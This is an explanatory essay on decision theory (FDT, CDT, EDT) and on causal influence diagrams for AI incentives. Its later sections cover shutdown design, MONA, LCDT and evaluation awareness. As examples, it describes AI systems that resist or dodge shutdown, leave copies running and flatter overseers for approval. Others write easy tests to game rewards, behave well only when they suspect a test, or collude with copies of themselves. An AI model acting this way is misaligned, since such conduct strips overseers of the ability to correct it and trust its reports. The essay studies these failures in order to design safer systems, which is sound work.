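MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent knows what state the world is in and what she would get from each option, she should choose the option with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this. He answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain by saying that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

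EDT agents follow this principle too, so defenders of FDT who reply that it just assumes CDT are wrong. The principle is weaker than the dominance argument for two-boxing, which compares acts across states that the agent is uncertain about. But it does assume that an agent should act on everything she has learned, which updateless theories deny. It also implies that the hitchhiker should not pay once she is in the city, and that the chooser in front of two transparent boxes should take both. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore needs a different objection to taking the bomb.

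MacAskill also doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, which makes the case less clear. A commenter on his essay points out that if she saw no bomb, she would take the left box. A real agent who sees a bomb can then conclude that the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent takes the right box. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb. In that case the chooser may wonder whether she is the simulation, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem.

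### Has she already lost the bet?

Defenders reply that an agent who would take the left box almost never finds a bomb in it. Of a trillion trillion such agents, about one burns and the others each save $100. Demski compares the unlucky one to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that it was a foolish bet. Another commenter says MacAskill's argument is like calling air passengers morons because their plane crashed. Demski adds that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a rule by its average result for all the agents who go through that process.

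But the gambler and the passengers choose before anyone knows the outcome, while the agent with the bomb chooses afterwards and still has a safe option. A passenger who learned at the gate that her plane would crash should stay behind, and an FDT agent would, because the warning doesn't depend on how she would respond to it. Whether there is a bomb does depend on how the agent would respond to seeing it, and the two sides disagree about whether this gives her a reason to take the left box once she has seen the bomb. Schwarz thinks it doesn't, and writes of his own case that avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table" for someone who has already received the demand.

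FDT agents don't generally ignore evidence. MacAskill worries that an agent who judges options by her earlier beliefs would order an avocado sandwich because she once expected to prefer it, even after discovering that she prefers hummus. Demski answers that, judged by her earlier beliefs, the best rule is to order whichever she turns out to like.

Two other replies are weaker. One of Schwarz's commenters argues that a perfect blackmailer would never send a demand to an agent who would refuse, so the case in which she suffers for refusing is impossible. Schwarz answers that he had a fallible blackmailer in mind. Another defender suggests that whoever receives the demand may be only a hypothetical version of the victim, and that her decision determines whether she is real. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His reply seems right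 unless the blackmailer simulates her victims.

A better reply shows what an agent loses by following Guaranteed Payoffs. A predictor offers her a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 or loses $1. She can refuse to pay if she loses, but he pays her winnings only if he predicted that she would have paid her losses. Once she has lost, paying is certain to leave her $1 poorer, so an agent who follows the principle refuses. The predictor expects this and never pays her winnings, so she gains nothing from a bet worth an average of 50 cents to someone who pays.

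Horror at the bomb may also distort people's judgment. A commenter points out that most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 but had a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. An FDT agent would then choose the visible $1,000 fine over the $100 charge whenever the predictor's error rate was below 10%. This choice still looks like a mistake, but it is much less shocking than choosing the bomb.

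### Cases that FDT agents do reach

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a case that FDT agents reach nearly every time. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy then wakes only those who, he predicts, will cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. Suppose waking is worth 100 and losing the leg costs 20:

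EU(cut) = 0.999 × (100 − 20) = 79.92

EU(don't cut) = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1

FDT therefore tells the agent to cut off her leg, although she has been awake for thirty years and keeping it can't put her back to sleep. This time 99.9% of FDT agents wake up, and all who wake lose a leg. They have to defend the choice on the grounds that most of them would otherwise never have woken, and the hitchhiker who pays can be defended in the same way. But losing a leg is harder to accept than handing over money, and this agent has no rescuer to whom she might owe anything.

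*An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, whose author favours FDT, describes Gauthier's middle position, on which an agent may abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave her worse off than never having made it. The hitchhiker should still pay, since without the commitment she would have died in the desert. By the same test, the woken agent should cut off her leg. But the agent who sees the bomb should take the right box, because she would otherwise burn to death to save $100. Schwarz's victim should likewise pay her dollar.

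Gauthier's test fits many people's intuitions about the hitchhiker and the bomb, but a predictor can exploit an agent who follows it. A blackmailer who knows that her victim will abandon a commitment to refuse is not deterred by that commitment. The test also rules out paying in the coin bet, because a loser who pays is worse off than if she had never committed to paying.

In a stranger case from Schwarz, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably never have been born, so under FDT he should have children and be miserable. A CDT agent with the same father would not have children and would have a better life.

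One of Schwarz's commenters objects that the case leads to a regress, since the father must have reasoned about his own father in the same way, and so on back to an ancestor for whom the argument fails. Schwarz replies that he assumed only a probable connection between father and son, and that he doesn't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. Defenders of FDT could call the comparison unfair, because the CDT agent benefits from a father who followed FDT. But the case still shows that an FDT agent may accept a worse life because someone else used the same decision procedure.

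### XOR blackmail

An EDT agent takes the right box to avoid the bomb but gives in to a different kind of blackmail. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either the house has termites or she would pay, but not both. The case is therefore called XOR blackmail, after the logical term "exclusive or". He explains all this in the letter. We assume he is never wrong.

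```
  Decision rule         Termites
     |      \           /     |
     |       v         v      |
     |          Letter        |
     |         /              |
     v        v               v
      Payment ------------> Money
```

An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying implies that she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing implies that she has them and loses $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses, because paying has no causal effect on whether she has termites. Whatever probability she now gives to termites, paying costs her an extra $1,000.

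An FDT agent also refuses. Setting her rule changes when she receives the letter but not whether she has termites. If the rumour has an even chance of being true, she compares:

| Her rule | Termites | No termites | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $500,000 |

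The CDT and FDT agents refuse for different reasons. Suppose each has received the letter and refused, and someone asks what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent says she would still have had termites and would have lost another $1,000, a hypothetical in which the infallible predictor has made a mistake. The FDT agent says the letter would never have come.

EDT's defenders can't use the tickle defence here, because the agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares add that requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help either, since she still prefers to pay when she knows that she is going to. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* reports that Arif Ahmed has briefly argued that EDT doesn't recommend paying. The essay disagrees with him but leaves the question open out of respect for him. On the calculation above, EDT does recommend paying, and anyone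 who knows that a homeowner follows EDT can make money by sending her such letters.

FDT and ordinary EDT disagree about XOR blackmail, but updateless EDT agrees with FDT that the agent should refuse to pay, since before the letter arrives her rule is no evidence of termites. To separate FDT from updateless EDT, *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* uses a predictor who checks for a gene correlated with two-boxing. Learning that her algorithm one-boxes would be evidence that the agent lacks the gene, so an updateless EDT agent takes one box. An FDT agent takes both, as she does against other statistical predictors. Neal similarly thinks FDT should recommend smoking even in his case where a lesion affects people's decision rules.

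### The act, the disposition and the design

The critics who say that the victim should pay and the defenders who say that refusers do better are often answering different questions.

| Question | When to compare the options | Answer in Schwarz's blackmail case |
|---|---|---|
| Which act is rational now? | After the demand arrives | Pay, according to CDT and EDT; refuse, according to FDT |
| Which disposition is best to have? | Before the blackmailer makes her prediction | Refusing, if she is accurate enough |
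| Which procedure should a designer build into a machine? | Before anyone can study the machine | It depends on all the situations the machine is likely to face |

Guaranteed Payoffs applies to the first question. It doesn't count against a disposition to take the left box, since someone with that disposition almost never sees a bomb there. Average winnings are directly relevant to the second and third questions, but they are relevant to the first only if the rational act is whatever the best disposition would produce, which the critics deny.

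*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* takes the narrowest view: "Decision theories are theories of rationality, not of how to program an AI." Its author grants that something like FDT might describe useful dispositions but doesn't consider this a reason to call the resulting acts rational. The essay reports that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. An earlier version listed Levinstein, who wrote the Damascus paper with Soares, as an exception, but a correction says he doesn't accept it either. This lack of support is some evidence against FDT as an answer to the first question, but much weaker evidence about the other two, which philosophers have studied less.

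MacAskill thinks decision theorists can usefully discuss all three questions, but he accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of moving between them, sometimes comparing acts and sometimes comparing the lifetime winnings of agents who follow a theory. He likens CDT and EDT to the rule that checkmate wins at chess, which defines success but isn't a guide to playing. A player needs other advice, such as not bringing the queen out early. In the same way, CDT can be the correct standard for which act is right without being the best procedure to follow.

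MacAskill's own proposal, global CDT, evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their causal effects. It can imply that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma but that it is best to be the kind of person who cooperates, for example if other people can recognise cooperators and treat them better.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the correct decision theory to also be the best one to adopt. They suggest it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct theory from loved ones for fear that they would adopt it and do worse. Demski adds that distinguishing the two questions doesn't answer their complaint about agents who would abandon their own theory for future problems, a complaint he applies to EDT as well as CDT. MacAskill replies that the best theory for a child to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his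 daughter to follow something else, but this would not show whether FDT was correct.

Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds by comparing theories only on fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does, not how she decides. They admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone punishes everyone who acts as an FDT agent would. The punishment depends only on acts, but the FDT agent always loses and others may win. Schwarz objects that the meaning of "depends" is also in dispute. A causalist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the box.

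Schwarz prefers to test the theories by comparing their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, because it doesn't count the blackmail that an FDT agent avoids. Schwarz admits he can't prove that this is the right test.

A designer can choose a machine's program without settling this dispute. She chooses it before anyone predicts what the machine will do, so she can compare programs by their ordinary causal effects. She doesn't need to know what would follow if a function had a different output, unless she wants the machine to reason that way itself. MacAskill points out that she also has to consider how much computation a program needs, and that no machine could calculate the expected utility of every possible act. He expects the best program to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT.

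She could also change the machine's goals. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others and perhaps has a vengeful streak. Suppose an agent values its twin's points as much as its own. With the payoffs used earlier for the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 4 to it if the twin cooperates and 3 if the twin defects, while defecting is worth 3 and 2, so it cooperates whatever the twin does. An agent too proud to pay blackmailers would also deter them, without any logical arrows. These CDT agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in worlds like ours.

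However, a machine whose pride always outweighs a loss of $1,000,000 refuses to pay even when the blackmailer is wrong about 1% of refusers. It then loses $10,000 on average to avoid paying $1,000. An FDT agent with accurate beliefs would pay that blackmailer.

Designers of language-model agents already have to decide how to handle threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores giving an agent an extra goal, so that people who want to threaten it will target that goal instead of something its user cares about. One of the basic prompts in the experiments tells the agent to ignore threats that aren't credible but always give in to highly effective ones. An agent that follows this prompt would pay Schwarz's blackmailer. Paying is the right act according to CDT and EDT, but if blackmailers can find out how the agent responds, they have a reason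 to threaten its user.

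## Causal influence diagrams: reading an AI system's incentives from a graph

A designer who has chosen a machine's program and goals still needs to know which things the machine will benefit from influencing. The most developed tool for finding this out is the causal influence diagram, a causal model in which the decision and utility variables are marked. Analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of systems trained to maximise some quantity.

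An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the system knows the variable's value when it decides. The decision has no equation until the system adopts a policy, or decision rule. An optimal policy maximises expected utility.

### Two incentives and their tests

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable. For the exact definition, let D be the decision, X the variable, U the utility, and X_d the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. Keep the system's actual decision, but let X alone respond as if the decision had been d. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the system has observed:

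E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

The graphical test is to look for a directed path from the decision to a utility variable that passes through X. The path has two parts because the system must be able to influence X and benefit from doing so. A system might benefit if yesterday's weather had been different, but the graph has no path from today's decision to yesterday's weather.

The other incentive is a response incentive. A system has one on X if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that in some circumstances an intervention on X would change the decision. To test for it, we first delete the arrow into the decision from any observation that provides no further information about the utility the decision can affect, given the decision and the other observations. We then check whether a directed path from X to the decision remains.

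Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their imaginary cohort, race influences which high school students attend, and the school influences their education and therefore their grades. Gender influences neither school nor grades. The predictor can ignore gender, so the first step deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so every optimal predictor treats some applicants differently because of their race, even though race is not one of its inputs. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes this path.

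Everitt and colleagues prove that no test based on the graph alone can improve on either test. If the path is missing, no set of equations that fits the graph produces the incentive. A path is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that at least one such set produces the incentive.

### A recommender rewarded for clicks

A recommender system chooses posts for a user and receives reward for her clicks. Its designers want it to suit her interests, but they don't want it to change her opinions so that she clicks more. Capitals mark the decision and the utility:

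```
  Original opinions --> Model --> POSTS --> CLICKS
          |                         |         ^
          v                         |         |
  Influenced opinions <-------------+         |
          |                                   |
          +-----------------------------------+
```

"Model" is the system's estimate of the user's original opinions. The path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks passes the test for a control incentive. No path leads from the posts to the user's original opinions, so the system can't change them, though it would benefit if they were different.

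Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. The recommender can show 100 calm posts or 100 polarising ones. Calm posts leave the user's opinions alone, while polarising posts make them more extreme. Her clicks depend on both the posts and her opinions:

| | Opinions unchanged | Opinions more extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 30 clicks | 20 clicks |
| Polarising posts | 25 clicks | 50 clicks |

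Calm posts get 30 clicks and polarising posts get 50, so the optimal recommender shows polarising posts. To apply the definition, we suppose the user still sees the polarising posts but holds the opinions she would have had after seeing calm ones. Clicks then fall from 50 to 25. The polarising posts get more clicks than the calm ones only because they change her opinions, since she initially likes them less.

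Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward. The system now receives reward for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, based on the user's original opinions:

```
                         +-----------------+
                         |                 v
  Original opinions --> Model --> POSTS --> PREDICTED CLICKS
          |                         |
          v                         |
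  Influenced opinions <-------------+
```

The user's influenced opinions no longer lead to the utility, so the recommender has no control incentive on them. Only the first column of the table counts, so it shows calm posts, which have 30 predicted clicks against 25. It still has a response incentive on the user's original opinions, through its model of them, so it still tailors the posts to her.

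The prediction must be about the original user. If the click model learned from people who had already scrolled through a hundred polarising posts, its predictions would include the effect that the designers wanted to exclude. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own.

Removing the incentive to influence users' opinions doesn't stop the recommender from influencing them. Suppose another user, with her original opinions, would give polarising posts 35 clicks and calm posts 30. The redesigned recommender shows her polarising posts, and her opinions become more extreme as a side effect. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader "impact incentive" that covers influence whether it helps the system gain utility or is only a by-product.

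### Shutdown instructions

Carey's thesis also applies the diagrams to shutdown, in a chapter that first appeared as a paper. There, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new chat window when she does. Their general model contains this chain:

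```
  Earlier     User's      System's                 User's
  behaviour -> request -> response -> Shutdown -> utility
```

The last variable is the user's utility, which may differ from what the developers trained the system to maximise. "Shutdown" covers any other programs the system has started, so a system that switches itself off but leaves copies running hasn't shut down.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system benefits the user, or at least does her no harm, on average if three conditions hold. The system must be obedient, meaning it would certainly shut down if someone intervened to set the request to "stop". The user must be vigilant, meaning she asks for shutdown whenever she would expect, given what she can observe, to be worse off if the system continued. The system must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would leave her with an expected utility of at least zero,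 where zero is a neutral outcome.

The proof divides the situations the user might observe into two groups. In the first, continuing would be worse for her than shutdown. A vigilant user then asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies, so she gets what shutdown gives. In the second, she does at least as well as she would with shutdown. Her average over both groups is therefore at least as high as it would be with shutdown in every situation, which caution guarantees is at least zero.

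Without the caution condition, a system could make itself indispensable by ensuring that shutting it down would cause a disaster. A vigilant user would then have no reason to ask it to shut down.

Obedience can matter even when a system already knows what the user wants. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user's request and then does the opposite of what she asks, but knows her values well enough to shut down whenever it should. It serves her well until her values change. If she comes to care only about being obeyed, its policy gives her an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down. A chatbot that follows her request without manipulating it doesn't have this weakness.

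They then compare four ways of designing such a system:

| Method | How it works | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Pays the system compensation so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown request | The system plans as if no request will come, and may build helpers that can't be shut down |
| Causal indifference | Plans for both requests, each set by intervention, and ignores its own influence on which one comes | The system has no reason to keep the user properly informed |
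| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The system learns the user's values from her behaviour and maximises them | It may ignore her instructions if it starts with mistaken beliefs about her values |
| Constrained optimisation | Maximises the task reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution | The constraints refer to the user's true utility |

Causal indifference uses the *do* of causal decision theory. With N for the reward for doing the task and S for the reward for shutting down, the system maximises:

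E[N | do(Request = continue)] + E[S | do(Request = stop)]

Intervening on the request removes the arrow into it from the system's earlier behaviour, so the system has no control incentive on the request. The system may still mislead the user as a side effect, just as the redesigned recommender may still change opinions, and a misled user may not be vigilant.

Constrained optimisation guarantees the three conditions if some policy can meet them. But a developer who could write down the user's true utility could build a system that maximised it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and see their definitions as targets for approximate methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the user, or penalising large and irreversible effects.

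### Work from 2025 and 2026

The control test has since helped to analyse a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action earns credit for rewards that arrive much later, so a system that writes the tests for a program in one step and the program in the next can learn to write easy tests. *MONA* (2025) proposes rewarding each action only for its immediate result and for the approval of an overseer, who considers later effects in the system's place. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind about the method, describes the approval as a human's sense of whether actions are generally good.

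In the diagrams, an ordinary reinforcement learner choosing an action has a control incentive on every state and reward from that step onwards. *MONA* proves that a MONA agent has this incentive only on the immediate reward, the overseer's approval and the state its action leads to. In the example, easy tests no longer benefit the system through the next step's reward. But because the incentive on approval remains, the system can still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

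Other recent work extends the framework or questions its limits. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) points out that a diagram with one decision-maker leaves out strategic interaction, and describes versions in which several agents respond to one another. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis of Everitt and colleagues "descriptive" because it infers an agent's incentives from a graph. Its own method is to install an incentive in a running agent and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes. This usefully complements the graphical analysis, because a diagram can represent the reward correctly and still fail to predict what a trained system does.

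### What the method assumes

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must know the causal graph. They think this is easier for AI systems than in most sciences, because many of the arrows follow from how the developer designs the system and its reward. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for building an influence diagram automatically, but it requires a causal graph and information about which variables carry value. However a graph is made, it doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and it is poorly suited to representing causal relationships that change over time.

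The choice of variables matters as much as the arrows. An analyst could leave influenced opinions out of the first recommender diagram and draw arrows to clicks only from the posts and the user's original opinions. The smaller graph would still be accurate, since posts do affect clicks, but it would not show the incentive to change opinions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) treats such decisions as a trade-off between detail and the big picture. The trade-off is difficult in safety work because an analyst must already suspect a route to manipulation to include it in the graph.

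The tests also describe an optimal agent, which *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* assumes "knows" its situation through design or training. Once training ends, a system may receive no reward, so its utility is a convenient fiction, justified if it helps predict what the system does. The paper concedes that this approach tells us little about systems with limited reasoning ability, or about inputs designed to confuse them. A real recommender may never discover that polarising posts increase its reward, or may learn a habit that its reward didn't favour.

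Everitt and colleagues' definitions also rest on a less visible assumption about decision theory, that the choice of policy can only affect the probability of things downstream of the decision. A CDT agent would agree, but the assumption fails when a predictor has read the policy before the agent acts.

### The same graph with a predictor

MacDermott and colleagues point out that earlier work on incentives analysed CDT agents, and that agents with other decision theories will face different incentives. They suggest that their diagrams, which have a separate variable for the decision rule, could be used to analyse those incentives too.

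A company uses a purchasing program. A supplier studies the program's decision rule and forecasts whether the program will claim a $10 rebate. If the supplier expects the program not to claim it, the supplier gives the company a $100 discount. The forecast is right 90% of the time whichever choice the program makes, and the program learns about the discount only after choosing.

```
            Decision rule
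             /         \
            v           v
      Rebate choice   Forecast
            |           |
            |           v
            |        Discount
             \         /
              v       v
               Savings
```

The usual test checks for a path from the rebate choice through the forecast to the savings. There is no such path, so by this test there is no control incentive on the forecast. If the same test starts from the decision rule instead, there is a path to the savings through the forecast and the discount.

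| Program | Expected change in discount from leaving the rebate | Change in rebate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT: sets its choice | $0 | −$10 | Claims it |
| EDT: conditions on its choice | +$80 | −$10 | Leaves it |
| FDT: sets its rule | +$80 | −$10 | Leaves it |

The $80 is the difference between a 90% and a 10% chance of the discount. An analyst using the standard test would correctly predict the CDT program's behaviour but would be wrong about the FDT program, which gives up $10 because of its rule's effect on the forecast. Looking for a directed path is the wrong test for the EDT program, because it responds to any statistical connection between its choice and the forecast, including one due to a common cause.

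If the programs saw the discount before choosing, the EDT program would claim the rebate too, while the FDT program would still leave it. So an agent's incentives depend on its decision theory and, for some theories, also on what it observes.

MacDermott and colleagues are concerned about proposals in which several AI systems police one another. These proposals rely on each system doing best by reporting the others, whatever the others do. A diagram whose arrows represent physical causation may show that one system's silence has no effect on another's, and therefore that the systems have no incentive to collude. But copies of a system that reason as FDT or EDT recommends could still stay silent together.

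### LCDT: an agent that thinks it can't influence anyone

If incentives depend on how an agent reasons, a designer might remove some of them by changing its reasoning. In 2021, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposed a version of CDT with this aim, called "lonely" CDT. Before deciding, an LCDT agent cuts the last arrow on every path in its causal model from its decision to another agent's decision. It treats its own future decisions as those of another agent. To replace each severed influence, it averages the other agent's behaviour over a fixed prior probability distribution for its own action.

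Suppose a system can send either a flattering report or a plain one to its overseer, who then decides whether to approve its work. Approval adds 10 to the system's utility, and the extra effort of flattery subtracts 1. The overseer approves 90% of the time after a flattering report and 60% of the time after a plain one. The system's prior gives each report a probability of one half, so after the cut it expects approval 75% of the time, whichever report it sends.

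| | Flattering report | Plain report |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| LCDT agent | 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 6.5 | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 |

The CDT agent flatters the overseer. The LCDT agent sees no point in it and sends the plain report.

The proposal is meant to prevent deception. In one test problem, an agent can't tell whether it is in training, watched by an overseer, or already deployed. Misbehaving in training brings a small reward and ends the episode, while misbehaving after deployment brings a larger one. A clever agent may behave well at first to reach deployment. An LCDT agent thinks nothing it does can affect the overseer, so it considers only the deployment case and always misbehaves. The post describes this as a success because the overseer sees the bad behaviour during training and can correct it.

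Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher who has designed similar agents, explains in a comment how LCDT relates to influence diagrams. The agent has two causal models. One is an accurate model of its interaction with the world, and the other is a planning model made by cutting arrows from the first:

```
  Accurate model                     Planning model

  REPORT ----> Overseer's            REPORT      Overseer's
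     |         decision                 |        decision
     |            |                     |            |
     v            v                     v            v
        UTILITY                            UTILITY
```

The agent finds the best act in the planning model and performs it in the real world. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the cut removes the control incentive on other agents' decisions. Causal indifference does the same for a single decision, the user's shutdown request. Holtman adds that LCDT leaves open where the accurate model comes from, how to identify the agents in it and what the prior should take into account. He considers LCDT a useful but imperfect safety mechanism.

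### What the agent loses, and where the risk goes

The drawback of losing this incentive is that the LCDT agent sends nothing if even a plain report takes some effort, because it doesn't expect the overseer to react. LCDT's proponents acknowledge in their post that such an agent can't even ask a human to open a door. Holtman expects LCDT to work better when the reward comes from a sensor and the humans are bystanders. Its proponents mainly want to use it for simulation, where the agent predicts what some trustworthy process would do and outputs that prediction, without needing to influence anybody.

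A more basic objection is that the agent plans with a false model. A commenter imagines an LCDT agent that can burn the kite a man is flying. The agent can't believe this will affect what the man does, so it burns the kite and still expects him to steer it left or right. Holtman pictures the man in the planning model still making the motions of flying a kite that isn't there. He says the calculation still produces a number for each act, but the number may be garbage.

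The post's defenders reply that the agent keeps its accurate model for learning and uses the false one only when it decides. One can also read the cut as restricting what the agent cares about, so that it knows it can influence people but gives that influence no weight. This reading removes the false belief, but for a tiny gain along a path that involves no agents, the agent would still accept any amount of harm that reaches people through their own or others' decisions. Evan Hubinger, who defends the proposal in the comments, accepts this. He says that LCDT is meant to make an agent honest about its faults, and that developers would see the harmful behaviour in training and correct it.

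That answer works only if the cut blocks every route to manipulation, which it does not. In another example from the comments, a person chooses between two buttons. The agent predicts which one she will press and swaps the wiring so that it has the other button's effect. The agent has then manipulated the outcome without influencing her decision. The post's defenders reply that the agent would have no reason to hide the wiring, which would help if someone checked it.

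LCDT also needs the agents in its model to be labelled. If the model represents a person as nerve cells, none of which is an agent, there is no arrow to cut, and an agent using LCDT would deceive her as readily as one using CDT. The post suggests that a system trained on human writing might learn to recognise agents, but gives no way to ensure this.

Critics also ask what LCDT contributes once someone has supplied the model. In the use its proponents favour, LCDT might add little to an opaque simulation that supplies the system's abilities and any tendency to deceive. If the system has to build the model itself, it must take steps now that improve its later reasoning, but an agent using LCDT assumes that such steps have no effect on its later decisions. Some other process must therefore do the learning, and nobody has shown that this process would be short-sighted in the same way.

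Training might even discourage correct labels. In the report example, an LCDT agent that recognises the overseer as an agent sends the plain report and earns 6 on average. One that models her as machinery keeps the arrow, flatters her and earns 8. Training that rewards results would favour the second agent.

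## A worked example: what a safety test shows

Before releasing an AI system, developers put it in invented situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. The count is useful only if the system would behave in much the same way with real users. Language models sometimes remark that a situation looks like a test, and researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the count understates how often it would misbehave after release.

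This worry has already led at least one outside evaluator to decline to judge a leading model's alignment, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. But a model that mentions tests and behaves well may be behaving well for reasons other than the test.

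### One gap, three explanations

The figures in this example are invented. A developer runs a model through 500 scenarios that look artificial and 500 that look natural. The model voices suspicion in 80% of the artificial scenarios and 20% of the natural ones. It misbehaves in 2% of the artificial scenarios and 10% of the natural ones, whether or not it has voiced suspicion.

| Cases of misconduct | Model voices suspicion | Model voices no suspicion |
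|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios | 8 of 400 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Natural scenarios | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All scenarios | 18 of 500 (3.6%) | 42 of 500 (8.4%) |

An analyst who saw only the bottom row would find misconduct more than twice as common without suspicion, and might conclude that suspicion keeps the model in line. The rows above it give no support to that conclusion. The type of scenario could explain the whole gap by affecting both suspicion and misconduct, as the lesion affected both smoking and cancer. The bottom row fits this common-cause model and a model in which suspicion does the work equally well:

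```
   Common-cause model            Suspicion model

     Scenario type                Scenario type
      /        \                        |
     v          v                       v
 Suspicion   Misconduct             Suspicion

|

v
                                    Misconduct
```

The two models disagree about what would happen if someone removed the suspicion and left everything else alone. On the common-cause model, the overall rate of misconduct would stay where it is:

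P(misconduct | do(Suspicion = no)) = 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

Under the suspicion model, every scenario would then have the no-suspicion rate, so the overall rate would rise from 6% to 8.4%.

If the developer has the whole table, she can rule out this suspicion model without an experiment, because the suspicion model predicts rates of 3.6% and 8.4% within each type of scenario. But to draw up the table, she has to sort the scenarios by the features that affect the model's behavior, and she may not know what those are.

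Nor does the whole table show that suspicion is harmless. Suppose that the model registers every artificial scenario as a test and no natural one, but that its remarks are only a rough guide to what it has registered:

```
  Scenario type --> Unspoken suspicion --> Misconduct
                            |
                            v
                     Voiced suspicion
```

If the unspoken suspicion lowers misconduct from 10% to 2%, this model reproduces every cell of the table. Voicing the suspicion makes no difference within a type of scenario, because the unspoken suspicion has already had its effect.

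| Rate of misconduct | Common-cause model | Suspicion model | Unspoken-suspicion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tests as run | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| With voiced suspicion removed | 6% | 8.4% | 6% |
| With all suspicion removed | 6% | 8.4% | 10% |
| In natural scenarios only | 10% | 7.4% | 10% |

If real users bring the AI model only natural situations, the last row is what matters for deciding whether to release it. On the common-cause model, suspicion has no effect, but the AI model would misbehave in 10% of real cases rather than the 6% the developer measured. Learning that suspicion has no effect should not reassure her, because her artificial scenarios would still understate how often the AI model misbehaves.

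The suspicion model gives 7.4% in the last row rather than 8.4% because a fifth of natural scenarios also arouse suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes a similar point. If a task itself makes a model suspicious, and the same tasks appear in deployment, the model will be suspicious there too, and the test remains a reasonable guide. Removing all suspicion can therefore overstate the danger, so the developer needs the amount of suspicion that real use would produce.

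### Is there suspicion that models don't voice?

The unspoken-suspicion model would be unnecessary if a language model's remarks were a good guide to what it had registered. Heidari and colleagues tested this on six language models whose internals anyone can inspect. They started with 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that the user was an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, and averaged the differences in activations across the pairs. This gave them a direction from "evaluator" to "real user", along which they could place any other prompt.

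In every model, a score based on this direction separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark in at least one layer. The score would put a randomly chosen pair, one of each kind, in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the models rarely mentioned being evaluated. Another language model, acting as judge, found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

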